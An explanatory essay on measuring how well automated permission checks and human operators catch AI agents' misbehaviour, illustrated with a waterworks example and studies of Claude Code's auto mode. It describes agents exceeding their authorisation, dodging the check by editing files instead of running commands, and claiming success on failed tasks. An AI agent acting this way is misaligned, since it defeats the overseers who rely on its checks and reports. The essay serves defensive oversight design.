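Suppose the agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful. A check catches 60% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the acceptable ones. The operator gets 3 real alerts and about 200 false ones, so about 1.5% of the alerts are real. Most alerts are false, even with a 2% false alarm rate, because there are 1,999 acceptable actions for every harmful one.

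Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% leaves about 10 false alerts a day. If the check still caught 3 harmful actions, 23% of its alerts would be real. But if the owner cuts false alarms only by raising the threshold, the check will also miss more harmful actions. The original check has a d′ of about 2.3. By the formula in the first section, a check with the same d′ and a false alarm rate of 0.1% would catch only roughly 22% of harmful actions.

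| | Original check | Better check | Same check, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate | 2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Harmful actions caught, of 5 | 3 | 3 | About 1 |
| False alerts a day | About 200 | About 10 | About 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1.5% | 23% | 10% |
| Time to review them, at 2 minutes each | Nearly 7 hours | 26 minutes | 22 minutes |

An operator would notice little difference between the checks in the last two columns, since both produce about a dozen alerts a day. The checks differ in how many harmful actions produce no alert, so an owner who judges a check by how rarely it interrupts people could easily pick the worse one.

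### What refineries and hospitals learned about alarms

In July 1994, an explosion and fires struck the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, found that too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective. A control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open, and the displays gave operators no overview of the process. Investigators counted 275 alarms in roughly the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or about 25 a minute.

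Engineers call this an alarm flood. *Alarm Systems*, published in 1999 by a British industry body, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, became a standard reference. Its benchmarks are an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The check with 203 alerts a day, or one every seven minutes, would exceed the first benchmark even without the plant's other alarms.

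Alerts can also come in bursts that an average rate doesn't show. If one faulty gauge makes the check flag 50 commands in five minutes, the operator needs a single alert that identifies the gauge and lists the flagged commands.

Alarm fatigue develops more slowly, as people learn that most alarms need no response. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed nurses and found that about 87% of alarms in intensive care and 99% on an ordinary ward needed no action. Nurses took longer to respond to an alarm when they had been exposed to more of these in the previous two hours. Nurses with many alarms may also have been busier, so the false alarms may not explain all of the delay. The operator of a check whose alerts are 98.5% false is in about the same position as the nurses on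 the ordinary ward.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode, the automated check in Anthropic's coding agent, combines fixed rules with a second AI model. By November 2026 it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The rules run first and let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review and undo later. Most other actions, including commands and web requests, go to the second model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the model to make a bad decision. Withholding the results protects the model from misleading text in files and web pages, but may also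 leave it without information about whose job a command would cancel.

The second model first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more slowly about the actions it flagged. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff's agents, and misses on 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted.

| | False alarm rate | Miss rate |
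|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

With 10,000 actions a day, 5 of them harmful, the slower stage would cut false alerts from about 850 to 40 a day but let through one more harmful action every two days. Raising the quick stage's threshold instead would be much worse, because by the d′ formula, cutting the false alert rate from 8.5% to 0.4% that way would have raised the miss rate to about 40%. These figures are rough because 52 actions is a small sample, but they suggest that a careful second check of flagged actions is worthwhile.

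In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

When a check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. The user takes over approvals only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry instead of an interruption. This suits programming better than running a waterworks, where a tank keeps emptying if a check wrongly blocks a pump start and the agent tries alternatives. A waterworks should therefore alert the operator the first time a check blocks any action the plant may urgently need.

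Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, test the check with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic gave the check more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The synthetic attacks were more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

In the comparison of real sessions mentioned earlier, 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode ones contained serious unrequested harm, but only sessions that a safety system had already flagged were counted. "Serious" meant at least 7 on a 10-point scale, where 7 is damage such as deleting rows from a live database. The gap held at every level of severity that Anthropic tested. These percentages need similar care because they also depend on how many harmless sessions the system flagged. If it had flagged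 950 manual sessions and 2,500 auto mode ones, and 60 of each contained serious harm, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the number of harmful sessions was the same.

### Why the miss rates differ so widely

Independent researchers have reported far higher miss rates for the same product:

| Test of auto mode | Harmful or unauthorised actions | Missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
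| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after the changes | Not reported | 7% | Not reported |
| Dangerous commands from the study with 1,053 testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not reported |
| Real actions that went too far | 52 | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ambiguous tasks, November 2026 | 24 | 54% | 37% |
| Ambiguous tasks, April 2026 | 142 | 81% | 20% |

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 routine requests, such as cancelling a user's old computing jobs or deleting old files. The permitted targets were alongside similar ones that belonged to other people or systems. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. The automated check blocked 27 of those 142 and failed to block the other 115 (81%).

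Part of the problem was that many actions never reached the second model. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a record, it often edited the file that listed the records instead. Auto mode allows edits inside a project without sending them to the second model, and 93 of the 253 actions were edits of this kind. A pumping station could have the same gap if it checked every command to the pumps but not changes to the file that stores their settings.

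The check also performed badly on the 160 actions it did examine. It blocked 30% of the unauthorised actions and 32% of the authorised ones, which gives a d′ of about zero. Repeated attempts at some blocked commands inflated the 32% figure, but there is no sign that the check could tell the two groups apart. With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely, compared with 29.7% with no check.

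Ji and colleagues stress that their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose cases at the edge of what the user had allowed. Agents also go wrong most often in such cases. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on instructions that varied in how clearly they specified the action and its target. The agents crossed a boundary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted.

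Ambiguous cases are hard for an automated check because the rule it needs to apply is often missing from the information it has. In the November study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reused the 128 requests with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three tools' checks missed between 54% and 93% of the unauthorised actions. But 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. A user might ask the agent to delete old files without mentioning that it should delete only the user's own. A human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess.

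Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated whose objects the agent could change, and in which part of the system. When the checks judged the same actions again, both kinds of error fell:

| | Missed before | Missed after | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

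Moving a threshold can't reduce both errors, because it reduces one by increasing the other. The agents also improved, and none proposed an unauthorised action when they repeated the 128 tasks with the extra sentence.

Using a stronger model as the check helped much less. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model declined to judge any of the cases that reached its second stage, and the product blocks any action without a verdict. False alarms on another set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134.

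Automated checks still made some errors when the rules were clear. A command may identify a job only by number, so the check also needs the earlier lookup that shows who owns the job. Codex's check approved some actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, apparently because it also rated the likely damage as low. An absolute rule therefore needs a hard limit that no risk estimate can override.

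The 8% to 26% range is probably optimistic for a real plant. The researchers took the extra sentences from the answer key, so their rules lacked the gaps that an owner's written rules will have. The checks are also inconsistent. Claude Code's checks missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions, all with the original requests.

The owner of a waterworks can't assume that any one of these percentages will hold there. A check will catch most plainly destructive actions, but may catch hardly any that look normal and break an unwritten rule. Before buying a better model, it makes sense for the owner to write down what each agent may change and find out which kinds of action bypass the check.

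### Warnings from the way an agent works

A statistical alarm can work without a set of rules because it detects signs that the agent is struggling. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested one on an agent that attempted 361 tasks on a desktop computer. The agent failed 71 tasks but claimed success at the end of 64 of them, so an operator who relied on it to report problems would have missed nearly all of the failures.

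After each step, CURA calculates a score, S, from signals such as how much text the agent has produced, whether it has written phrases like "not working", and whether the screen is changing as it does in successful runs. It keeps a running total, W:

new W = max(0, old W + S − 0.5)

One odd step is weak evidence, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed, but a running total is a practical way to combine many of them. Ordinary steps keep the total near zero, while a series of odd steps raises it past a threshold and sets off the alarm.

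| Limit set for false alarms | Actual false alarm rate | Failures detected | Median warning before the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 steps |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 steps |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 steps |

The strictest setting gives the longest warning, probably because it catches mainly the long failures.

These false alarm rates are per run, not per action. At the middle setting, the alarm went off in about 30 failed runs and 19 successful ones, so about 60% of the alarms were real. That is far higher than the 1.5% in the invented example, mostly because a fifth of the runs failed. If one run in 1,000 failed, fewer than 1% of the same system's alarms would be real.

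CURA is best at detecting prolonged failures. It detected 61% of failures in tasks that used several programs, 22% in web browsing, and none in media-player or document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently with the wrong result. It also can't detect an agent's mistaken belief when the work goes smoothly. At the pumping station, it might flag the agent with the stuck sensor, because that agent keeps speeding up the pumps to no effect. It would probably miss an unauthorised setpoint change, because that takes only one command.

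An alarm that only counted the agent's output caught 34% of failures, while CURA caught 41% at a similar false alarm rate. The counting alarm is much simpler, so an owner could reasonably start with it. Either alarm needs a new threshold whenever the agent changes. CURA's false alarm rate tripled when Kumar and colleagues gave the agent a stronger model for planning.

The response to an alarm also matters. Stopping every flagged run would have cut the share of tasks the agent fully completed from 80% to 72%, because some of those runs were going to succeed. The researchers got better results by having a stronger AI model correct the agent. They didn't test whether a person could use the warnings as well.

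### Trusting a silent check too much

An operator who gets no alert may assume that nothing is wrong. In the example with 5 harmful actions a day, the check flags about 203 actions and passes the other 9,797, including 2 harmful ones. This is a useful reduction in risk, because the chance that any given action is harmful falls from 1 in 2,000 before the check to about 1 in 4,900 among the actions that pass. If the check performs as auto mode did on the ambiguous tasks, the lack of an alert is almost no evidence that an action is harmless.

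A driving study suggests that people watch less carefully when a safety system rarely seems to miss anything. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people supervised a simulated self-driving car whose automatic emergency brakes missed some hazards, worked perfectly or braked for no reason. Drivers were more vigilant with the less sensitive brakes and handled a potentially fatal failure better. More autonomy made their performance worse, whether the brakes missed hazards or braked for no reason.

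Seeded faults can harmlessly remind operators that the check can miss things. Installing a worse check at a waterworks for that purpose would be dangerous, because a miss could burst a main. The waterworks can also simply tell operators what the check misses. The air traffic students who knew that their computer aid would overlook a few conflicts caught those conflicts about as often as students without the aid. A statement such as "This check catches about three in five harmful commands and doesn't examine changes to the settings file" is more useful to an operator than a green light.

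Human monitors can't tell from an absence of alerts whether an automated check has found no problems or has crashed. The display should therefore show when the check last examined an action and how many actions it has examined that shift, and the agent should pause if the check stops working.

### Which decisions should still reach a person

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) says that the rules for involving people have to weigh the burden of interrupting them against the risk of an irreversible mistake. With the earlier figures of one real alert in 68 and two minutes per alert, the operator spends about two and a quarter hours to find one harmful action. That is worthwhile if it prevents a burst water main, but not if it only prevents a slightly inefficient pump schedule. The estimate assumes that the operator reads the sixty-eighth alert as carefully as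 the first, which the hospital results make doubtful.

When harm arrives faster than a person can respond, the check should act alone and tell the operator afterwards.

Questions of permission should go to someone who can answer them. Auto mode's misses were largely mistakes about what the user had agreed to, and a model can't work that out through more reasoning if it lacks the information. If the agent tries to change something that its written permissions don't mention, the check should hold the action and refer it to the engineer responsible. The engineer's answer can then become a written rule, so that the same question doesn't keep coming back.

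A person should also decide whether an agent may change its own permissions, the check's rules or the alarm limits, however harmless the change looks, because one bad approval could let many later actions through unexamined.

Operators might also review some of the actions the check has passed. An operator who reviewed 20 of the 9,797 at random each day would find a harmful one only about once every eight months. It would be more useful to review the 20 that could cause the most damage if the check were wrong, such as those that affect an interlock or can't be undone.

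## Testing whether the monitoring works

To measure how much misbehaviour the operators miss, the pumping station's owner can insert seeded faults and count the ones they catch.

Published detection rates can't replace such a test. Dhanorkar and Passi point out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks and indirect measures. Yet many organisations depend on people to catch an agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 AI systems in real use, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

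### Fake bombs in real luggage

Airports already test their security officers with threat image projection. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb or other weapon to the picture of a real passenger's bag, then records whether the officer reports it. Schwaninger and Wales trace the idea to a 1964 comment about radar monitors and industrial inspectors by Broadbent, a psychologist who studied the vigilance decrement. Many countries now require airports to use projected images, partly to identify officers who miss too much.

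Scores on projected images seem to measure real detection ability. At one European airport, 728 officers saw about 1.2 million of these images over four years. Their scores predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint.

In the same data, an officer's score became reasonably reliable only after about 100 images, and only if the images were hard enough that officers missed more than a tenth of them. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling results and using a large, representative library of threats. It also recommends allowing for difficulty, since a knife seen edge-on under a laptop is much harder to find than one lying flat in an empty bag.

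Some projected images also look fake. Security officers judged that 24% of the images in one sample had visible flaws. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger) warns that an artificial appearance could undermine the method. An officer who learns to spot the flaws may score well without getting better at finding bombs.

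A misbehaving agent is harder to detect than a bomb in a bag because the evidence may be spread over several screens or two weeks of records. Airport screening is therefore a good precedent for measuring whether people notice a fault, but a weaker one for measuring whether they understand it and stop it in time.

### Inserting faults at the pumping station

The owner should choose the faults from the station's list of hazards, including some that consist of locally reasonable actions. Four might look like this:

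| Seeded fault | What the person sees | Why it does no damage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bypasses the interlock on pump 2 | A bypass flag, a running pump and a low inlet flow | The real interlock stays on, and the low flow is simulated |
| A pressure sensor sticks | One gauge fixed at 5.2 bar while pump speed and the second gauge rise | Only the displayed readings change |
| The agent fails to start a pump | A falling tank level and no new command | The real agent fills the tank as usual |
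| The agent raises the hillside pressure by 5% five times | Five permitted changes in the record for the morning review | The engineer reviews an altered copy of the record |

A seeded fault should reproduce everything the operator would see in a real one. Boeing's simulator tests left out most of the alarms, which made the pilots' task look easier than it was. If the station's test freezes one gauge but keeps the pump speed steady, the operator won't see the change in speed that would be the best clue to a real fault, and the test may make the task look too hard.

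The test can also be dangerous, because an operator who is looking at simulated readings can't see the real ones. A second person should watch the real readings throughout, and the software should end the test as soon as a real alarm sounds. If the operator responds to the test by stopping pump 2, the software should intercept the command, or the station should be able to manage without that pump. Faults that are unsafe to simulate on a working plant should be tested in a simulator. CISA and ASD's ACSC similarly advise owners to test AI systems on separate equipment before putting them into production.

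Operators should know that the owner runs such tests, but not when. Software can pick the times at random, as long as they include the beginning and end of shifts, quiet nights and busy mornings. Testing only in the first few minutes of a watch would overstate how well operators perform. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for security screening, cites a study in which performance, measured with projected images, fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

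The operator should learn that a fault was a test only after responding to it fully. If they find out as soon as they raise the alarm, the owner can't tell whether they would have diagnosed the fault correctly or stopped it in time. After the test, someone must remove the false entries from the station's records, or the next shift may start looking for a sensor fault that doesn't exist.

Mitchell and colleagues note that no list of faults will be complete. But someone who didn't design the monitoring should write some of the faults, because the designers will tend to think of the dangers their screens already display.

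### What to write down

For each fault, the owner should record when the operator noticed a problem, what they thought was wrong, what they did, and whether they finished before the harm would have become irreversible. Suppose operators monitoring an agent that runs a pump notice 36 of 40 faults, diagnose 33 correctly and stop 24 in time. They detect 90% of the faults but would have prevented the damage in only 60% of cases. Nine of the 16 failures come after a correct diagnosis, so a clearer alarm would help less than a quicker way to stop the pump.

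A log of button presses won't record what the operator thought was wrong. The simplest way to record this is to ask them for a one-line reason when they raise an alarm, before they know whether the fault is real.

Testers should also count false alarms. An engineer should investigate each alarm that doesn't match a seeded fault, because some may be real misbehaviour.

Recording how much of an AI system's work humans review is also useful, because systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

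### What 36 out of 40 tells the owner

With only 40 faults, luck has a large effect on the result. A common way to allow for this is the Wilson interval, which gives the range of true detection rates that fit the result reasonably well:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)]/(1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of faults caught, n is the number inserted, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If operators catch 36 of 40 faults, the interval runs from about 77% to 96%, so they may be missing anywhere from one fault in 25 to nearly one in four.

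Operators can catch every fault in a test and still miss some in practice. If they truly miss 5% of faults, the chance that they catch 60 in a row is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 4.6%, so a test with no misses in 60 trials still allows a true miss rate of about 5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the miss rate after a test with no misses. To show that the miss rate is below about 1%, the owner would need roughly 300 faults without a single miss.

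Comparing two displays takes even more faults. If a new display raises the true detection rate from 80% to 90%, the owner would need about 200 faults with each display to have an 80% chance of confirming the improvement.

These calculations also assume that each fault is an independent trial. If all four misses came from one operator who saw only five of the faults, the average is a poor guide to that operator's performance or anyone else's. The owner should investigate the misses, though five faults are too few to judge the operator's ability.

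The average can hide differences between faults as well:

| Kind of fault | Inserted | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interlock bypass | 15 | 15 | 80% to 100% |
| Setpoint raised without approval | 15 | 15 | 80% to 100% |
| Small increases that add up | 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| All faults | 40 | 36 | 77% to 96% |

The 90% detection rate depends on how many faults of each kind the owner inserted. If small increases made up four fifths of the agent's real misbehaviour, the same operators would catch about 68% of it. Replacing the ten hard faults with ten more interlock bypasses would probably raise the score to nearly 100% without making the town safer. The owner should report the detection rate for each kind of fault separately and insert more of those that are both dangerous and hard to see.

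Someone has to decide whether the result is good enough. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer and colleagues report one seminar working group's view that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement. It is best to make that judgement before the test, when nobody has a result to defend. If the agent wrongly bypasses the interlock four times a year, operators who stop 60% of the bypasses in time will lose about three pumps every two years, while operators who stop 90% will lose one every two and a half years.

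### Why frequent faults give flattering results

Inserting all 40 faults over two training days would be faster, but would probably overstate the share of faults that operators catch on an ordinary night. People catch a larger share of targets when targets are common, as Wolfe's volunteers did.

The false alarm rate can help the owner estimate by how much. Suppose that during training an operator catches 90% of the faults and wrongly flags 10% of the acceptable actions, which gives a d′ of about 2.56. On ordinary shifts, the same operator flags only 0.5% of acceptable actions. If their ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed, then:

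z(H) = d′ + z(F) ≈ 2.56 − 2.58 ≈ 0

H ≈ 50%

This operator caught nine out of ten faults in training but would miss about half of them on an ordinary shift. The estimate is rough, but the owner can make it without inserting more faults, because ordinary shifts contain plenty of acceptable actions.

Realistic testing is slow. A station that inserts one fault a week would take 40 weeks to insert 40. If five operators shared them equally, each would need nearly ten years to reach the 100 trials it took to score airport officers reliably. The station can therefore measure its monitoring as a whole, but it cannot fairly rank its operators. A company with 30 similar stations could insert 300 faults in ten weeks and pool the results.

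Even one fault a week is probably more than the agent would produce by itself. The operators will know this and may be more alert, which is good for safety but means the measured detection rate applies only while the tests continue. Some may also come to assume that every fault is a test and respond more slowly. Recording response times should reveal this.

The owner should repeat the test when the agent, the displays or the staff change. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) treats how often to test as an open question. A sensible minimum is to retest whenever the agent's underlying model changes, since its mistakes may then look different.

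### Evidence that proves very little

An owner who hasn't run such a test may offer other evidence that the monitoring works, most commonly the name of the person responsible. A name is useful after an accident, but it doesn't show that the person will notice a problem in time. Uber's test car in Tempe had an assigned operator when it struck and killed a pedestrian in 2018.

An approval log records that someone pressed "allow", but not how carefully they checked the request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of approvals for rubber-stamping, and asking people to give a reason when they agree as well as when they disagree. Both are good habits, but an audit may find no mistaken approvals simply because bad requests are rare. If one approval in 1,000 is a mistake, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

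Nor is the monitor's confidence worth much, since most of the programmers who missed a hidden defect were confident in their work.

The absence of reported incidents is more persuasive, but it is still weak evidence. Suppose an agent makes dangerous mistakes at random, averaging two a year, and each causes an accident unless the operator stops it. If operators stop 90% of them, the chance of a year without an accident is about 82%. If they stop none, the chance is still about 14%, so roughly one in seven stations with useless monitoring could show the regulator a clean year. The real share would be higher, because some misbehaviour does its damage slowly and some goes unnoticed for months.

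### What the authorities ask for

Of the binding rules, those in the EU's AI Act for "high-risk" systems come closest to requiring a test. The current text on human oversight, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers, the companies that develop such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override or stop the system, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

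The European Commission's *Article 26* page covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. The pumping station's owner would have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to monitor how the agent runs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the owner had reason to think the agent might present a risk even when used as instructed, it would have to tell the provider and the authorities, and suspend the agent's use.

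These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed both articles but did not otherwise change them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review notes that Annex III includes critical infrastructure.

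The pumping station's agent would probably be covered from the earlier date. For water supply, the Act covers AI used as a "safety component". Under the amended text, this includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, but not one used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as improving performance. It would be hard to argue that an agent able to bypass interlocks is used only to improve performance. However, a system already in use on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for public authorities, in which case it must comply by 2 August 2030.

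The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is more specific about industrial plant, but it is voluntary. It recommends involving operators in decisions about critical operations, auditing regularly, and training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor or their own senses. It also recommends that owners know how often the AI system produces false positives and false negatives, and track its effectiveness with performance indicators. These measures assess the AI but not the person monitoring it.

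| | What it asks about the human monitor | Legal force | Does it demand a measured detection rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support | The same | No |
| CISA and partners | Involvement in critical decisions, and training to check the AI's output | Voluntary | No |

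An owner could therefore comply with all three on paper without knowing whether operators catch half of the agent's misbehaviour or nearly all of it. Airport security is stricter about this, at least in countries that require projected images.

Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways an auditor might check compliance with Article 14. One is a checklist, with items such as whether there is a stop button and whether the overseer has been told about overreliance. The other is an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and the auditor measures whether they detect bad outputs and intervene correctly. A checklist takes little time or expertise, but an auditor using one may certify oversight that doesn't work. A test needs time and people trained in experimental methods, and its result may not apply to another plant. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two,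 for example by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear answer.

Relying on the checklist alone seems too lenient for a critical system, because it can give a clear but wrong answer. The station may have a stop button, a training certificate and a named operator, yet still lose a pump within three minutes. It would be better to use the checklist to find obvious gaps, then test the faults that could do the most damage.

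Langer, Lazar and Baum also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always explain afterwards why its approach was the best possible. European standards bodies are working on these standards, and delays in that work were one reason for the postponement. A future standard could require a measured detection rate, although the articles do not.

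The rules may even discourage testing, because a very bad result might give the owner a reason to suspend the agent under Article 26. Regulators could remove this incentive by requiring the test. Until then, an owner can adapt the CISA guidance, which recommends going back to non-AI systems when the AI's performance falls below a threshold. The station could revoke the agent's permission to change interlocks or setpoints whenever operators stop too few seeded faults in time.

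### Four conditions for effective oversight

A poor result tells the owner that something is wrong, but not what. The seminar report by Langer and colleagues, from a meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, names four factors that determine whether oversight is effective. Overseers need access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Each kind of failure in the test points to a different one:

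| Pattern in the test | Condition probably missing | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Operators miss the stuck sensor at every hour of the day | Access to knowledge | Show the second gauge |
| They diagnose the bypass correctly but can't stop the pump in time | Power to act | Give them a direct stop button |
| They catch faults early in a watch and miss the same ones later | Self-control | Add breaks and reduce the workload |
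| They notice a fault but let it pass to avoid an argument with a manager | Fitting intentions | Stop penalising false alarms |

The last pattern, in which an operator notices a fault but raises no alarm, is the easiest to overlook, because a test that records only alarms will count it as a failure to notice. Talking to operators after a fault goes unreported may reveal it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding an AI system should not harm anyone's career. At a waterworks that judges operators by how much water they deliver, every precautionary stop would count against them.

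Gaube and colleagues measure the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, meeting all four conditions isn't enough if the damage is done in nine seconds, before a monitor can intervene.

### Can oversight make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 such policies and concludes that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that these policies can do harm by creating a false sense of security, making flawed systems look legitimate, and letting the agencies and vendors responsible for those systems shift the blame to the overseer. Green recommends that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, and then provide evidence that the proposed oversight works.

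Green was writing about government decisions, such as those on welfare or bail, but the argument also applies to the pumping station. Suppose a regulator is unsure whether to let an agent bypass interlocks, and agrees because the owner promises that an operator will have to approve each bypass. If the operator then approves most of the dangerous requests, the promise has made the town less safe, because without it the regulator might have insisted on a hard limit.

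One reply is that people do more than catch errors. In a talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, Lauber-Rönsberg listed accountability and human agency among the possible aims of oversight, alongside reducing risk. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also includes being able to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood and could influence it. If the agent cuts water pressure to one district to protect another during a drought, residents can reasonably expect a person to have made that choice, to explain it and to reconsider it if they object, even if the agent never makes a technical mistake.

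The reply is convincing for decisions where people disagree about what is fair and there is time to think. It is much weaker for a stuck sensor at night, when residents mainly want the pipes not to burst. It also depends on the overseer having real power. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. If a pump failed before anyone could have reached the stop button, blaming the operator wouldn't make the company more accountable.

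Green's objection and the reply are therefore compatible. The owner can make an engineer answerable for how the town shares its water in a drought, regardless of the engineer's detection rate. But if the owner tells the regulator that an operator will prevent burst mains, the regulator should ask how many seeded faults the operators stopped in time.
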